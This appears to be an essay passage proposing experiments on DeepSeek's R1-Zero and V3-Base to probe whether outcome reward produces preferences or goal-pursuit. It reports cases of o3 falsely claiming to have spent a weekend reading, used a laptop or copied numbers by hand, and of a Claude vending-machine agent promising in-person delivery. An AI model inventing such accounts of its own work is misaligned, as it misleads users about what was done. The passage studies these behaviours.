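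One could give R1-Zero and V3-Base the beginning of a recipe, a news report or a letter, without the "User" and "Assistant" labels of R1-Zero's training prompt, and have each model continue it. One could then compare the probabilities that V3-Base assigns to R1-Zero's continuations and to its own. The passages from R1-Zero with relatively low probability would be worth reading. In them, R1-Zero might interrupt a recipe to recheck the quantities, or end a letter with a boxed answer.

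If R1-Zero continued a love letter or a recipe in the ordinary way, that would be evidence against an optimizer that pursues its goals everywhere. It would be only weak evidence against an optimizer that is active only under the training prompt, since R1-Zero was trained with the same prompt template for all 5.3 million answers. Odd continuations would be more informative, but they could have two causes. A boxed answer at the end of a love letter would look like a habit that had earned reward. Rechecking the amount of flour in a recipe might instead mean that the model had begun to write like a careful problem solver outside the rewarded tasks.

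Marks and colleagues found that some of Claude's traits do spread in this way. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a numbered list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no dialogue around it, the model always changed the subject. R1-Zero would be a useful comparison because it had none of Claude's extensive training to avoid harm.

### The coin-flip test

In the second test, a coin flip, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually had the user's coin land on the task it preferred, while its base model showed no such bias.

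Marks and colleagues used five tasks that Claude liked and five that it disliked. They paired each liked task with each disliked one and used every pair twice, swapping heads and tails, which gives 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 versions. The swap corrects for the possibility that a model may write "heads" more often regardless of the tasks. If it writes "heads" 60% of the time, the preferred task comes up 60% of the time in half of the versions and 40% in the other half, which averages 50%.

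The Assistant's traits may be leaking into other text, but the result has at least two other possible explanations. The network may have its own preferences that match the Assistant's, or it may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

R1-Zero would need an extra step, because nobody knows what it prefers, if anything. Researchers could first let it choose between pairs of tasks many times. If it chose inconsistently, there would be no preferences to test. If it consistently chose, say, contest problems over essays, the researchers could put those tasks into the coin-flip text and compare R1-Zero with V3-Base.

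A tilt towards mathematics would still need a control. R1-Zero produced millions of answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic during training, so it may simply predict that a problem comes next, whoever has to solve it. The control could be a story in which a teacher flips a coin to choose a task for her pupils. If the coin landed on mathematics more often than chance there too, the tilt would reflect this prediction rather than a preference. If it did so only when the Assistant had to do the task, outcome reward alone would have produced something like a preference. That would be an important finding, though R1-Zero could also be simulating a mathematician who enjoys mathematics.

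### The argument from o3

OpenAI's o3 is a better-documented example of a model inventing things about itself after heavy training with reward. One commenter on an AI forum described o3 claiming to have spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" reading something, when in one case the reading had taken 36 seconds.

The commenter argued that this is a strange thing to call a lie. No user would believe it, as o3 could surely have worked out, and o3 would gain nothing if the user did, since people would rather have their answer in 36 seconds. But a human who had done the same job might well say it truthfully. The commenter called it "base-model-style improv", meaning that the model plays a person it knows little about and fills in the details. On this view, the base model's habit of improvising characters can survive a lot of outcome reward, as the sharpened simulacrum reading would predict.

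The argument is weaker for o3's claims about having used a laptop or made phone calls, as the commenter admitted. In one case that Marks and colleagues cite, o3 blamed an error on having copied a number by hand from a screen where the number had wrapped onto another line. A user who believed this would trust the rest of the work more.

Another commenter suggested instead that reward had taught o3 to claim it had done careful research. If OpenAI used an AI model to grade some of o3's work, such claims might have earned higher grades, even if no human would believe them. OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training to rule this out. The absurdity of the claims counts against this explanation less than it seems to, because a learned habit can persist where it no longer helps.

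Inventions of this kind don't require unusually heavy outcome reward either. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Developers train Claude at length to be an assistant, so this claim might come from a persona that the assistant training strengthened. The same might be true of o3, which also had assistant training, so o3 is only an analogy for R1-Zero. When o3 talks as if it had a weekend and a laptop, nobody can say how much of that persona came from pre-training, how much from assistant examples and how much from reward.

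R1-Zero would be a cleaner case for studying why models claim to have had human experiences. A program checked its answers, so claiming to have worked hard couldn't have raised its grade, and it wasn't fine-tuned on assistant examples that it could copy. If it told a user that it had spent the weekend on a problem, the claim would most likely come from the people, or the chatbots, in V3-Base's training text.
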